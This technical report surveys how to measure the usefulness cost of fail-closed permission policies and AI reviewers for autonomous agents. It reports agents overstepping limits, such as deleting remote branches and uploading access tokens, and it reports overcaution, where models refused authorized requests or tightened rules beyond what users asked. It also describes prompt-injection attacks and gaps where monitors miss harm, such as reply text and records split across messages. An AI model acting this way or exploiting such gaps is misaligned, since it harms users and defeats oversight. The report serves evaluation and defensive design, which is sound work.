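# Measuring the usefulness cost of fail-closed permission policies for autonomous agents

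## What fail-closed permission policies are and what they can cost

A fail-closed permission policy blocks any action by an AI agent that hasn't been expressly allowed, for example by a written rule, a list of approved websites or a person clicking "approve". Companies use these policies to limit the damage an agent can do when it goes wrong. They also block harmless actions, so anyone choosing between policies needs to know how much useful work each one prevents.

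### Agents, tool calls and what goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are pieces of software that read a mailbox, run a command, fill in a web form or change a file. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model emits a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and its arguments. Other software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. Permission policies apply before each call is carried out, when software can still inspect it and hold it back.

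Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about its coding agent, describes some of them. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and there were attempts to run migrations against a production database. These actions were overeager, meaning that the agents took harmful or unauthorized steps while trying to do the user's task. Nobody had attacked them. Agents also misjudge how far an action reaches, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy.

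Prompt injection does involve an attacker, who plants instructions in a web page, file or email that the agent will read, hoping to divert it from the user's task. The attack can work because a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text. Anthropic also lists the possibility of a model pursuing a goal of its own, which the company said it did not currently see in practice. Whatever the cause, the remedy at the permission layer is to stop the action.

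### Failing closed and failing open

Every permission check needs a default for actions its rules don't cover. A fail-closed policy blocks those actions, while a fail-open policy allows them.

The idea is older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing secure systems. One is "fail-safe defaults", which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They argued that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block legitimate access, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow access that should be refused, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Designers of a large system will also give some objects too little thought, so they should deny access by default.

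Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a fail-closed configuration in which a server reviews the agent's actions before they run. If the server returns no verdict, perhaps because the check timed out, Claude Code denies the action, according to Anthropic's product documentation.

In the 1975 argument, people notice a wrongful refusal quickly, but they notice because it stops their work. A person at a terminal could complain to an administrator, whereas an agent running overnight may retry, look for another route or give up. Saltzer and Schroeder also asked for "psychological acceptability", meaning protection easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly, and a safe default that interrupts every few minutes works strongly against this. Their principle of "complete mediation" requires a check on every access and scepticism towards schemes that save effort by remembering an earlier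 answer, such as a "don't ask again" button.

### One task under four kinds of policy

Suppose a user tells an agent: "Pay the invoice in this email and post the receipt to the team tracker." The agent has to

1. open the email and read the payee, account number and amount;
2. open the payment website and sign in;
3. enter and submit the payment;
4. save the receipt;
5. open the tracker and post the receipt.

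The user has authorized a payment without naming the payee or the sum. Both come from the email, which a fraudster may have written. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, classifies tasks by how much the user leaves unspecified. It includes a very similar task, paying a bill stored in a text file, in which the user specifies the action but not its parameters. Because the user leaves these details open, an honest invoice and a forged one lead to tool calls of exactly the same form, which makes the invoice difficult for any policy to handle.

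Default denial means refusing every tool call that no rule allows. The rules are usually an allowlist of the tools, commands, recipients or sites that an agent may use without asking. For example, Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode denies any call that would otherwise have prompted the user, but still allows reads inside the project folder and actions on the allowlist. Anthropic recommends it for automated pipelines, where nobody is present to answer prompts. Under such a policy, the agent reads the email but stops at the payment website unless someone has listed it. Without a payment there is no receipt to post, so the posting step also fails, even if the tracker is on the list. Adding the payment tool to the allowlist lets the agent finish the task, but also lets it pay the forged invoice. A list of approved payees would block the forged invoice, but it would also block the first legitimate invoice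 from any new supplier.

Origin gating limits which websites an agent may read, act on or move data between. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address. Browsers keep origins apart so that a malicious page cannot read the bank account open in the next tab. Agents undo some of that separation because their tasks span sites. Google warns that a compromised agent free to interact with any site effectively bypasses the isolation in its Chrome browser. The invoice task involves at least three origins: the mail service, the payment site and the tracker. If the email links to a payment processor the user has never mentioned, a strict gate blocks that unfamiliar origin and the task ends there. Posting the receipt then moves financial data from one origin to another. Gates are meant to prevent this kind of transfer, but here the user asked for it. Google first released a simpler form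 of gating in Chrome and said it would tune the system to reduce "unnecessary friction".

A confirmation prompt pauses the agent until a person approves or refuses a proposed action. SecurityWeek reports that Chrome's agent requests confirmation before it opens banking or medical sites, signs in through Google's password manager, completes a payment or sends a message. Rules like these would interrupt the invoice task three times, or four if posting to the tracker counts as a message. The user could catch a forged account number at the payment prompt, but only if the prompt displays the number and the user compares it with something other than the email. Some products have also blocked certain actions entirely. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asked before purchases and emails, and AARP reported that OpenAI had also trained it to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. If this supplier accepts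 only transfers, such an agent can't pay the invoice even with the user's approval.

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, whatever the program attempts. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, network access is off by default, the operating system typically confines the agent to the current project folder, and a separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A sandboxed agent could read a saved copy of the invoice, check the arithmetic and draft the tracker entry without asking for approval. Paying and posting both need the network, so the errand stops at those steps unless an allowlist or an approval prompt permits the access. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. Sandboxing suits programming, where much of the work stays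 in one folder, far better than it suits errands that depend on outside services.

### What products offer

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for agents, and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found three recurring aims among the proposals: little effort for the user, formally grounded rules, and deterministic enforcement, meaning that ordinary code or the user, not an AI model, decides whether an action complies. Every proposal pursues at least one aim, but none achieves all three. Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission.

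The commercial agents clustered at two extremes. Four of the five relied on frequent confirmation prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission attached, and Michael and Roesner found no way to grant approval in advance. Products that dropped prompts tended to replace them with an AI reviewer that users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser. Writing from OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar dilemma in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Before the company added an automatic reviewer in April 2026, Codex users could either accept frequent approvals or give up oversight by choosing Full Access mode.

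Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log recorded that the action required no approval. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. Counting prompts under that setting would have underestimated how much a real approval requirement reduces usefulness, because the setting did not always require approval.

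The products have since changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that automatic review would be the default on several subscription plans from August, and an October update extended it to most Claude apps on those plans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page, now directs users to a successor product. The survey's description of constant prompting is therefore partly out of date, but its concern about opaque reviewers now applies to more people.

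### Four forms of cost

As the invoice errand shows, a policy can make tasks fail, require people to give approvals, add time and computation, and lead users to stop delegating some of their work.

Failed tasks are the easiest loss to count. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that deterministic policies had reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of errands in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office software. That figure is for runs with no attack under way and nobody to step in when the policy stops an action. If a person is available, some tasks that would have failed need that person's approval instead.

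How many approvals a task needs depends on what the person has to approve as well as on how strict the policy is. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a ten-item to-do list, where each item requires a consequential action. If the agent treats the email as untrusted, the user must approve each action separately. If the user vouches for the email, the agent can carry out all ten actions without asking again, but that single decision carries the risk of all ten.

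Fail-closed policies also use time and computation in less visible ways. A separate AI reviewer adds a round trip before the action runs. Anthropic notes that each check sends part of the session's transcript along with the pending action, and that this counts towards the customer's usage on some accounts. Refusals take time and computation too. In most of the unsuccessful runs that Kolluri and colleagues examined, the agent kept attempting actions that failed the policy check and made no progress. A prompt that appears after the user has gone home delays the invoice until morning.

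The hardest cost to observe is the work that users stop delegating. A user interrupted four times over one invoice may pay the next one by hand, and the logs will contain no failed task or refused action. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that they drew firmer boundaries around sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions. Some of that restraint is good judgement, which no policy should try to erode. To count the rest as a cost, a researcher would have to know what people would have delegated under a less tiresome policy.

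Users can also respond to friction by switching the policy off. They may use a bypass mode or another blanket approval, meaning a standing permission so broad that later actions are no longer checked. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode as of June 2026. Anthropic published the figure while making the case for its automatic reviewer, and the figure alone doesn't establish that strict prompting led people to use bypass mode. But because it may have, a measurement has to include whether users keep the policy on. If a user gives the agent standing permission to make any payment, the agent will pay every invoice without interruption, including forged ones. A study that assumes the prompts are still on will then credit the policy with protection the user has already removed.

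## Choosing what to measure

Researchers measure how much a permission policy reduces an agent's usefulness by scoring the agent on a set of tasks with the policy switched on. Some runs contain only ordinary work, while in others the researchers plant an attacker's instructions in an email or web page that the agent has to read. These tests produce five basic rates, and a policy can do well on any one of them while being useless or unsafe in practice.

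### Completion, attacks and errors

The clean completion rate is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present. *AgentDojo* (2024) reports it as "benign utility". Comparing this rate with and without the policy is the most direct way to measure how many tasks the policy prevents the agent from completing, but it does not measure safety. An agent that pays every invoice it receives will score well, because the clean runs contain no forged invoices. The rate also does not count how often a person had to click "approve".

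Completion under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task. *AgentDojo* counts a run as completed only if the attack also caused no side effects, whereas *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) scores completion and the attack's success separately, so an agent that pays the right supplier and then also pays the attacker has completed its task. A low figure is hard to interpret on its own, because the policy may have blocked the work or the planted text may have distracted the agent.

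The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. An agent that does nothing scores zero, the best possible result. Ma and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they tested CaMeL, a defence that keeps an agent's planning separate from the untrusted content it reads. With the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.7, CaMeL cut attack success from 2.85% to 0.27%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 62.8% to 25.8%. In three groups of open-ended tasks it completed nothing, which left nothing to attack. Ma and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but the pattern also appears elsewhere. In *CT0* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity models, one guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64 and completed ordinary tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. Another guard allowed 2 successful attacks and 22 completed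 tasks, so the two guards look almost equally good on attack success alone even though the agent completed far more tasks with the second.

The attack success rate also depends on which attacks the tester counts. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, leaves out runs in which the agent was too weak to reach the planted content, so that a weak agent isn't scored as a safe one. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar exclusion when testing a command shell that tracks where data came from. The tests covered 19 attacks, run three times each. With no approver present, 51 of the 57 runs counted under the loosest sandbox and only 39 under the strictest. Excluding the rest gives a cleaner measure of how the defence handles the attacks it meets. But if the policy itself kept the agent away from the poisoned page, the exclusion omits protection that the policy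 provided, so a tester should publish results with and without the excluded runs.

The remaining two rates concern single actions. The false denial rate is the share of legitimate actions that the policy blocks, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. A policy can reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything, or a false denial rate of zero by allowing everything, so neither rate is very informative on its own.

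Both rates give every action the same weight. If a policy blocks one legitimate call in five, its false denial rate is 20%, whether it blocked the invoice payment or an optional second look at the email. The miss rate also leaves out any action that doesn't pass through the checkpoint. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that checks every tool call against formally specified rules. Some attacks on customer-service and travel agents do their harm through the text of a reply, which the guard never inspects. These attacks succeeded in 30.2% of guarded runs, compared with 41.0% of unguarded ones.

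Some researchers combine safety and usefulness into one score. *Kairos* (2026) multiplies the clean completion rate by one minus the attack success rate. This is easy to calculate, but it treats 90% completion with 10% attack success as equal to 81% completion with no successful attacks. A company whose agent makes payments would probably prefer the second. Multiplying averages also hides how often the agent completes its task and resists the attack in the same run. If an agent completes half its attacked tasks and half the attacks succeed, the product is 25%, but the share of runs with both good outcomes could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

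Scoring each case before averaging solves that second problem. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) pairs a prohibited use of some data with an authorized one and gives credit only if the agent avoids the first and completes the second:

C = (1 − D) × A

Here D is 1 if the prohibited use goes through, A is 1 if the authorized use succeeds, and both are otherwise 0. Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a related score in *TACT-Bench* because refusal rates alone would favour an agent that refuses everybody. They tested two guards on six models. The first guard reduced attack-induced failures by 8.4 percentage points on average and the second by 9.4. The paired score rose by 8.6 points with the first guard but only 2.0 with the second, because the second interfered much more with legitimate requests.

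### Counting approvals

None of these rates records how much human help the agent received. Kolluri and colleagues proposed two measures that do. Both begin by counting v, the number of tool calls in a run that fail the policy check. Each of those calls needs a person's approval. For a test with n tasks:

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v ≤ k) ÷ n

Approval load = the sum of v over all completed tasks

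TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes with no approvals, TCR@1 allows up to one approval per task, and TCR@∞ has no limit, so it is the ordinary completion rate. The load leaves out failed runs because a person watching an agent repeat blocked actions would probably refuse some of them and stop the run, so any count of approvals in those runs would be a guess.

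Suppose an agent under some policy can solve eight of the ten tasks in a test, and those eight need 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 5 approvals. A second agent has no such policy and must ask for approval before every consequential action, such as sending a message or changing a file. It solves the same eight tasks with 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 6 approvals.

| Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@2 | TCR@∞ | Approval load |
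|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the policy | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 9 |
| Asks every time | 0% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 19 |

Kolluri and colleagues mainly criticize earlier papers for comparing numbers from opposite ends of this table. Those papers scored defended agents with no approvals allowed (TCR@0) and undefended agents as though someone had already approved everything (TCR@∞). In the example, that means comparing 40% with 80%, so the policy appears to halve the agent's useful work. If neither agent gets any approvals, the comparison is 40% with 0%, and the policy looks like a large gain. If both get unlimited approvals, they complete the same tasks, and the policy saves ten interruptions.

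Whether the criticism is fair depends on what people would do without the policy. Kolluri and colleagues assume that they would use an agent that asks for approval, as many products do by default. But plenty of people use bypass modes, in which the agent never asks. Without the policy, their agents complete 80% of tasks with no approvals. With the policy on and nobody available to approve anything, that falls to 40%. The older comparison measures this loss correctly, but it has to be reported with the difference in attack success, since bypass users have also given up protection against attacks.

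Kim and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier paper, avoid the problem by testing every defence twice, once with an ideal approver that refuses every call the attack influenced and approves all the others, and once with no approver. They ran OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol model on 17 office-style tasks. With the ideal approver, the model completed 96.1% of runs in a lax sandbox, with 6.7 approvals per completed task, and 88.2% with Flowsh, with 1.2 approvals per completed task. In a strict sandbox, it needed no approvals but completed only 47.1%.

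Without an approver, Flowsh's completion rate dropped to 58.8%, while the lax sandbox's was still 94.1%. But all 51 counted attacks succeeded against the lax sandbox, and none of 40 succeeded against Flowsh. The attacks were deliberately harsh, giving the attacker control of everything the model produced once the planted text reached it. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unattended needs the figures without an approver, and someone who plans to supervise it needs the figures with one.

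### Four agent designs on AgentDojo

Kolluri and colleagues used their measures to compare four designs on the AgentDojo errands and repeated each experiment five times. The simplest, Basic, asks for approval before every consequential call.

The other three use information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and carries them along as the agent works. One label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and another records who may read it. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. Before a consequential call, ordinary code checks the labels. The call passes if the agent decided on it using only trusted data. A call that sends data out can also pass if every recipient already has permission to read that data. Calls that fail the check go to a person.

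Basic-IFC is the Basic agent with these checks added. Fides also hides untrusted content from the planning model. The planner receives only a placeholder, such as a name standing for the body of an email, which it can pass to a tool or use to query a second, isolated model about the content. The planner can read the content itself if necessary, but its whole working context then becomes untrusted. Prudentia, the paper's new design, builds on Fides and also gives the planner the labels and rules. The agent can then do its consequential work before it reads anything untrusted, or avoid reading untrusted content altogether.

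The results with OpenAI's o3-mini were:

| Design | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@∞ | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| Basic-IFC | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| Fides | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |

Here too, the choice of baseline determines whether Fides looks better or worse. Under the older comparison, Fides scores 50.1%, 12 points below an undefended agent at 62.5%. When neither agent gets any approvals, Fides leads Basic by 26 points. With unlimited approvals, Basic and Basic-IFC complete the same share of tasks, but Basic-IFC, which adds the checks, needs a third fewer approvals.

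Allowing one approval per task raises Basic from 24.3% to 54.4% and shrinks Prudentia's lead over it from 35 points to 12. Most of the benefit of the more elaborate designs therefore goes to people who want to leave the agent entirely alone, though Prudentia still does better than Basic for people willing to approve once per task.

The paper tested 2025 models, so its percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for current agents. Among the models tested, the strongest made the best use of the rules. With GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, Prudentia reached a TCR@0 of 72.7% and a load of 7.3, compared with 35.1% and 52.0 for Basic.

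### Why one endorsement can replace ten approvals

Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of data, which Kolluri and colleagues call endorsement, whereas approval covers a single action. Endorsement reduces the number of requests to the user in the ten-item to-do list described earlier. Once the agent reads the untrusted email, its context stays untrusted and every later consequential call fails the check. If the user endorses the email first, the system relabels it as trusted before the agent reads it, so all ten calls pass.

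Endorsing data doesn't always interrupt the user less than approving individual calls. Prudentia is instructed to request endorsement if it predicts that it will make more than one consequential call after reading the data. Otherwise, it reads the data without endorsement and asks the user to approve the consequential call, if it makes one. Some tasks require neither endorsement nor approval. In one run, a user asked for a summary of a day's appointments and a link to reset a password. The agent had to read untrusted calendar entries and an email, but it only had to display what it found, so it finished without interrupting the user.

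Endorsement also makes a single click riskier. A user who endorses a forged invoice email also approves the payment, with no later prompt to catch the mistake. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for releasing private data. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so they preferred to have the user judge each one.

### Where the approval measures mislead

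An agent's approval load can fall because it fails more tasks. In the ten-task example, if the agent under the policy gives up on the task that needs five approvals, its load falls from 9 to 4. That looks like a big improvement, but the agent now completes seven tasks instead of eight. When Kolluri and colleagues ran Fides with GPT-4o, its load was only 7.8, compared with 59.4 for Basic, but it completed 56.3% of tasks, compared with 72.2% for Basic. Some of the difference in load probably comes from tasks that Fides didn't finish.

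The load also grows with the number of tasks in the test, which makes it hard to compare across studies. Dividing by completed tasks, as Kim and colleagues do, fixes this but still doesn't account for failed tasks. Their strict sandbox gets a perfect score of zero approvals per completed task, even though more than half the tasks fail. Studies should report a completion rate with either version of the load.

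Both TCR@k and the load count all approvals equally. Checking a recipient's name takes a few seconds, while checking a supplier's account number properly might take a phone call. Endorsing a long email thread counts as one intervention, even though the user should read the whole thread first. In Flowsh, one approval can cover every file change a command made. Two systems with the same load may therefore require very different amounts of attention. Timing also matters, since five requests in one minute are easier to handle than five spread over an afternoon, when the agent may sit idle waiting for each answer.

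The assumption that matters most is that the approver never makes a mistake. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person approves legitimate calls and rejects every call that comes from an attack, so no attack can succeed in their AgentDojo comparison. In the Flowsh results under the lax sandbox, none of 50 attacks succeeded with an ideal approver and all 51 succeeded without one, so the approver supplied all of the protection. Real people are less dependable, as the later section on confirmation prompts shows.

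A tester can measure how reliably people review requests instead of assuming they make no mistakes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if people approve requests as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its policy suggests. It recommends recording how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests slipping in harmless test proposals that contain a material error to see whether approvers notice, and blocking those proposals before they take effect. With this data, a tester could replace the assumed perfect approver with one who errs at the observed rate.

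Kolluri and colleagues calculate TCR@0 from runs in which every request is approved, by counting the completed runs that needed no approval. They don't rerun the agent with every request refused. An agent that met a refusal might find a permitted route to the same goal, so its unattended completion rate could be somewhat higher than TCR@0.

Neither measure includes computing costs. Kolluri and colleagues estimated that a banking task run with GPT-4o cost 0.4 US cents under Basic-IFC and 3.9 cents under Prudentia, though they hadn't tried to reduce this cost. A few cents is cheap compared with a person's time, but the nearly tenfold difference would matter to a company running millions of tasks.

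### How small error rates add up

A false denial rate describes one action, but people care about whole tasks, which may involve hundreds of actions. If a policy wrongly blocks a share p of legitimate actions, and the errors are independent, then the chance of at least one wrongful block in n actions is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Anthropic reported a false denial rate of 0.4% for its automatic reviewer. At that rate, the chance of at least one wrongful block in a session of 100 independent actions is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. For 500 actions, it is about 87%. Keeping the chance below 5% for 100 actions would require a false denial rate of about 0.05%, or one error in every 2,000 legitimate actions.

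Some papers report the rate for whole runs directly. In *DreamGuard* (2026), the false positive rate is the share of safe runs in which the guard intervenes at least once. The same guard could therefore have a rate of 0.4% in one paper and 33% in another, so a reader would have to check the definitions before comparing them.

The independence assumption also matters because errors often cluster. A rule that wrongly blocks a command will block it again when the agent retries. Suppose 100 sessions of 100 actions each contain 40 wrongful blocks in total, a rate of 0.4%. If all 40 occur in one session, that session is probably ruined, but only 1% of sessions are affected. If they occur in 40 different sessions, 40% of sessions have one block each. A tester who has the session logs should count affected sessions directly and use the formula only when there are no logs.

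The harm from a wrongful block depends on whether the agent can recover from it. If every wrongful block ends the session, the 33% figure is also the share of sessions lost. If the agent recovers from each block with probability r, and recoveries are independent, the chance of losing the session is 1 − (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ. With the same 0.4% rate (p) and 100 actions (n), an agent that recovers from half of its wrongful blocks loses about 18% of sessions, and one that recovers from 90% loses about 4%.

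When Anthropic's reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. Anthropic says that a wrongful block usually leads to only one retry. After three denials in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and calls in a person. In an automated run with nobody to call, it ends the process, so the same rate of wrongful blocks can do more damage.

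Sankar and colleagues tested the effect of explaining a refusal, using five small and medium-sized Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks. Without a guard to block calls that broke a rule, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. With a guard that reported only that a call had not gone through, completion fell to 68.9%. When the guard also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm, completion was 70.9%. The two-point gain from explanations could be chance, but two other results also suggest that explanations help. Agents retried blocked calls less often, and the share of denied actions that they later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

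Even 9.1% looks very low beside Anthropic's account of agents that usually find another way, but the two cover different kinds of denial. Anthropic was describing wrongful blocks, whereas many denials in the customer-service test were correct, such as those that stopped an agent from changing another customer's order. After a correct denial, the agent shouldn't carry out the action later. To measure the harm done by false denials, a tester has to separate them from correct ones and then check whether the user's task still got done.

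## Setting up a fair comparison with and without the policy

To compare an agent's work with and without a permission policy, a tester should:

1. fix the model version, the agent software, the tasks and the starting state of each task;
2. run every task without the policy and again with it, restoring the starting state before each run;
3. repeat both sets of runs several times;
4. check the final state of accounts, files and mailboxes, as well as the log of what the agent did;
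5. compare the results task by task, reporting how many tasks the agent lost under the policy and how many it gained.

### Running the agent both ways

Testers need the runs without the policy because agents fail many legitimate requests on their own. In *SUDOBENCH*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave ten models office requests and told them who was asking and what that person was allowed to do. They calculated that even with a perfect check, which blocks every unauthorized action and no authorized one, the models would still have failed 37% of the authorized requests. When models gave a reason, the most common one was that the material was sensitive. A tester who looked only at runs with the check switched on might blame the check for all of those failures.

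The tester should also name the baseline, since the previous section showed that using an agent that never asks for approval as the baseline can give the opposite result from using one that always asks.

The two versions of the agent should differ only in the policy. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) compared a payment agent with and without a check on its transfers, with identical instructions in both versions. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies for teams of agents and added text about the policy to the agents' instructions. Both designs are reasonable, but the second measures the combined effect of the instructions and the enforcement. If an agent's instructions in the product include the rules, its instructions in the test should too.

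Repeated runs are necessary because a language model's output is partly random. Suppose an agent completes each of 97 tasks 90% of the time. If a tester runs the whole set twice with no policy, about 17 tasks will turn out differently the second time. If the policy had been on for the second run, the tester might have blamed it for the eight or nine tasks that succeeded the first time and failed the second. Comparing the no-policy version with itself gives a direct estimate of this noise. Xu and colleagues made 90,000 runs, but only one for each combination of task, model, team structure and policy. One of their policies appeared to raise completion by 1.1 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Nano, which could be luck or an effect of the added instructions.

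Scoring the final state avoids relying on the agent's own account of what it did, but a blocked side effect can then look like a gain in usefulness even when the agent does no extra work. *Deny Without Disabling* includes a test on 24 scenarios adapted from AgentDojo, in which the agent receives a prohibited action alongside its legitimate task. Adding an enforcement gate raised the number of scenarios scored as completed from 9 to 21, although the agent made exactly the prescribed legitimate call in only 5, with or without the gate. In one scenario, both versions created the lunch event the user wanted, but the version without the gate failed the final check because it also forwarded a private email.

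The tester needs to check the log as well as the final state, because a later legitimate action may overwrite the effect of a prohibited one. A task that the agent finishes after a denial counts as completed only if the prohibited effect did not occur.

Totals can hide which tasks changed. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models that review an agent's proposed actions and approve or block them. When one reviewer had to give a structured explanation in an enforced format instead of a bare decision, the number of legitimate requests that went through rose from 60 to 71 out of 80. Thirteen previously stopped requests now went through, but two that had gone through before no longer did. One of those two was a $75 refund, within an employee's $100 limit. A company that issues such refunds every day might prefer the original version of the reviewer,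 despite its lower total.

The tester should also record why each task failed. Jing and colleagues tested the structured explanation with and without enforcing its format. Both versions stopped all 80 forbidden requests, but the version without enforcement let through only 10 legitimate ones, compared with 71 with enforcement. Without enforcement, the reviewer gave an unusable answer in 125 of 160 cases, and the software blocked the action each time. A test that counted only blocked attacks would have given this broken reviewer a perfect score. The way to fix those losses is to repair the output format, since loosening the rules would not help.

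### Choosing tasks

A test made only of attacks can't measure how much useful work a policy blocks. Uchibeke's study, for example, sent 14 models 4,371 attacks that people had written during a public competition with prize money. In the three settings where the rules allowed some recipients and forbade others, 140 of 76,842 runs without the check sent money to a forbidden recipient, compared with none of the 69,297 runs with the check.

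The check allowed 25,453 of the 25,640 transfers it examined in those settings, or 99.27%. Uchibeke, who works for the company behind the check, warns against treating this as evidence that it rarely interferes with legitimate work. Every request in the test came from an attack, so the figure doesn't measure how often the check would block such work. About 97% of the transfers also came from a single setting, in which the agent's instructions authorized documented payments to one approved address. The test was therefore very unlikely to reveal a problem with other kinds of payment, such as the first payment to a new supplier.

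A fair task set includes the legitimate work that the policy is most likely to hinder. For the policies in this report, this includes paying a new supplier, following a link to an unfamiliar site, moving data between services at the user's request, and deciding on the next step from the content of an email. The set also needs routine work, and the tester should report the two groups separately. Suppose a policy blocks 60% of payments to new suppliers and 2% of everything else. If payments to new suppliers make up half of the test, the policy blocks 31% of the test tasks, but it would block only about 5% of tasks at a company where those payments make up 5% of the work. With separate results, readers can calculate the average for their own mix of tasks.

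Xu and colleagues built 600 tasks covering finance, healthcare, law and five other fields, with no attacks in any of them. The difficulty in every task is that the work the user wants is next to actions the user has reserved. In one, an agent has to check pending supplier payments and draft a batch for approval, but it also has access to the tool that issues payments. The agents work in teams, so one agent often passes part of the job to another.

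One study compared two policies. The first derives rules from the user's original request and checks every action against them. The second passes the rules from agent to agent with the work, and each agent may tighten them but not loosen them. The second policy nearly eliminated unauthorized actions, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that a task required and cut completion by as much as 36.3 points. The first left more unauthorized actions but lowered completion by only 1.6 points on average. Under the second policy, agents could not foresee what others would need later, so they tightened the rules far beyond what the user had asked for. A test can reveal this problem only if its tasks include required work.

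### Pairing authorized and unauthorized requests

The most demanding tests present the same operation twice, once with permission and once without, so a policy that always blocks or always allows gets one case in each pair wrong.

Jing and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios, each with one operation in four contexts, two lawful and two forbidden. A refund, for instance, might be lawful while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden once the manager has revoked it. The operation itself, including the amount and recipient, stays the same. Three security experts independently labelled all 200 contexts and agreed unanimously on 186. When a reviewer approved an operation, the software carried it out in a test environment, and separate checks read back the resulting balances, database records and files.

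Two of the eight reviewers, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard (an open-weight model from OpenAI), made no mistakes on the 160 contexts set aside for testing. Qwen3Guard, a harmful-content filter that Jing and colleagues included as a control, let through all 80 lawful requests and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones.

A perfect score on one task set didn't carry over to another. Jing and colleagues also collected 1,215 test requests from public examples for two access-control systems, OpenFGA and Cedar. Safeguard wrongly denied 174 of the 767 lawful requests. Qwen3.5-27B approved 757 of them and wrongly approved only 1 of the 448 forbidden requests. Requiring both reviewers to approve a request prevented that one error, but it also blocked 171 lawful requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved. That would be a bad trade for most companies, though it might be worth making if the single error could empty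 a bank account.

These were isolated decisions about already proposed operations, so they can't show whether an agent would find another way to finish its task after a wrongful denial.

*Deny Without Disabling* applies pairing to teams of agents that share sensitive records, using the paired score described earlier. In one experiment, each episode contained two records of the same type, one the agent was allowed to disclose and one it wasn't. A filter that recognized only the type of data withheld most of the prohibited records but never got both halves of a pair right, because it withheld the permitted ones too. After the researchers tied each permission to a specific record and enforced it in code, the system got about 99% of pairs right.

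Another experiment split a record among several agents, so that no single message contained all of it. The system let through 413 of 480 prohibited disclosures when it checked each message separately, and none when it checked the messages together. The agents completed 459 of 480 authorized disclosures either way, so checking the messages together did not appear to make the agents less useful.

That result needs adjusting before it applies to a fail-closed policy, because the system let an action proceed when it couldn't tell which record the action involved. In a further experiment with the record split among 15 agents, the system failed to identify the record in 19 of 168 cases. All the authorized disclosures still went through because the gate failed open. A fail-closed gate would have blocked both the prohibited and the authorized disclosures in those 19 cases, losing about 11% of the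 legitimate work.

### Replaying recorded actions or rerunning the agent

A tester can either rerun the agent with the policy switched on or replay an earlier run, working out which of its actions the policy would have blocked. A replay takes less compute and removes the random variation in the agent's choices.

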